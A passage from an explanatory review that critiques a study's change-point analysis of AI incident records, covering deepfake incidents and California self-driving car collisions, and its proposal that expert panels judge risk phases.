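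Months with no incidents are also a problem because zero has no logarithm. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to every count, but the choice of constant can create a step or reverse one. Suppose the model correctly predicts an average of 0.3 incidents a month in the early years and 6.5 later, so there is never any excess risk. Adding 0.5 to each count gives an average excess of about 0.8 in the early years and 0 later, which looks like a fall in risk. Adding 0.01 instead gives −2.2 and −0.1, which looks like a large rise.

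The date of the break also depends on the settings. With a higher penalty, PELT found three segments, the last beginning in March 2022. With a lower penalty, it found five, and the large jump came in January 2023, when the raw counts also surged. Combining the averages from the two versions shows that excess risk from March to December 2022 was only about 0.08 standard deviations above the mean, below the researchers' threshold of 0.14 for the high-risk phase. The segment beginning in March 2022 passes that threshold because it includes the months from January 2023 onwards.

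The main analysis gave the stars a 24-month half-life, which put the break in September 2021. Shorter half-lives put it in February 2022. The main deepfake breaks are also spaced in multiples of five months, so the algorithm probably could not have chosen a date between October 2021 and March 2022.

Abraham and colleagues link the March 2022 break to the release of the face-swapping programs Roop and FaceFusion. But they write in their appendix that Roop set off the viral growth of 2023, which would have been too late to cause the break.

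The change from a low level to a higher one still appeared with different half-lives, penalties and thresholds. Recorded deepfake incidents therefore very likely rose to a new level, as the raw counts already show. But every version used the same incidents and the same two kinds of proxy, so none could test whether journalists and editors had become more likely to record a deepfake. The result therefore does not establish that λ(t) rose in March 2022.

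"Irreversible" is also too strong, because from February 2025 excess risk in the five-segment version fell back to 0.05 standard deviations above the mean, even though recorded incidents were at their highest. This could mean harm per use had fallen or that the exposure index had grown too fast.

The policy results rest on even less data. The largest apparent success was a change to TikTok's rules in August 2020, after which excess risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations (adjusted p = 0.002). The test compared the three months before the change with the three months after. At 0.2 to 0.3 incidents a month, those six months would contain only one or two incidents. The paper's contrast between effective rules for platforms and ineffective international agreements depends heavily on this result.

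### Models and expert judgement

Abraham and colleagues conclude that neither their models nor similar ones can determine the phase of a risk by themselves. They propose that expert panels decide, as public health agencies do during epidemics, using the models as one source of evidence.

The demonstration on self-driving cars covers only California and excludes the Tesla incidents because humans were supervising those cars. Reading the reports for signs of new deployments produced three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in California in February 2016, a Cruise crash in June 2022 that marked the company's expansion, and the Cruise crash of October 2023. The period in which PELT found the highest official collision counts falls roughly between the last two.

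This reading used details from the reports that models of monthly counts leave out, such as which company was involved, whether a human was supervising, and where the car was driving. An industry expert can also recognise a change in exposure or recording that would otherwise look like a change in risk. Since incident dates cannot separate p from λ, some judgement of this kind is unavoidable, even if only in choosing a prior.

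The demonstration is still weak evidence that experts would do better than a model. The researchers did the reading themselves, without a panel, and they already knew what had happened to Cruise. They also assumed that companies would not make their cars more dangerous, so that the number of incidents depends mainly on miles driven. In doing so, they assumed an answer to the question of whether risk per mile changed.

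One of the researchers' turning points also fits the official record poorly. Collisions averaged 16 a month from January to May 2022 and 10 a month for the rest of the year, so they fell after the June event that was supposed to mark an increase in risk. The researchers acknowledge that their method identifies changes in deployment, not in the underlying risk. The method could help an analyst decide where to look for a change in exposure, but it does not estimate a rate.

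Mengesha and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the study, give expert judgement a smaller role. They rank it third among their four tiers of evidence, below direct measurements and estimates built from several proxies, because the result depends on who is on the panel. They recommend giving no estimate if the experts cannot agree.

A confident judgement can also spread further than the evidence justifies. An AIID blog post in early 2026 called deepfake fraud "a default business model". According to Abraham and colleagues, the Guardian reported four days later that a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale. They see this as a sign that the public wants clear declarations and that whoever makes them must be careful.

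A fairer test would be to give several experts only the AIID reports and ask them to estimate when collisions per mile changed, with a range of dates for each change, before they see any official data. The same experts could then do this again with the model's results. Comparing both sets of answers with crash records that include commercial driving would show whether the experts are more accurate than the model and whether its results help them.
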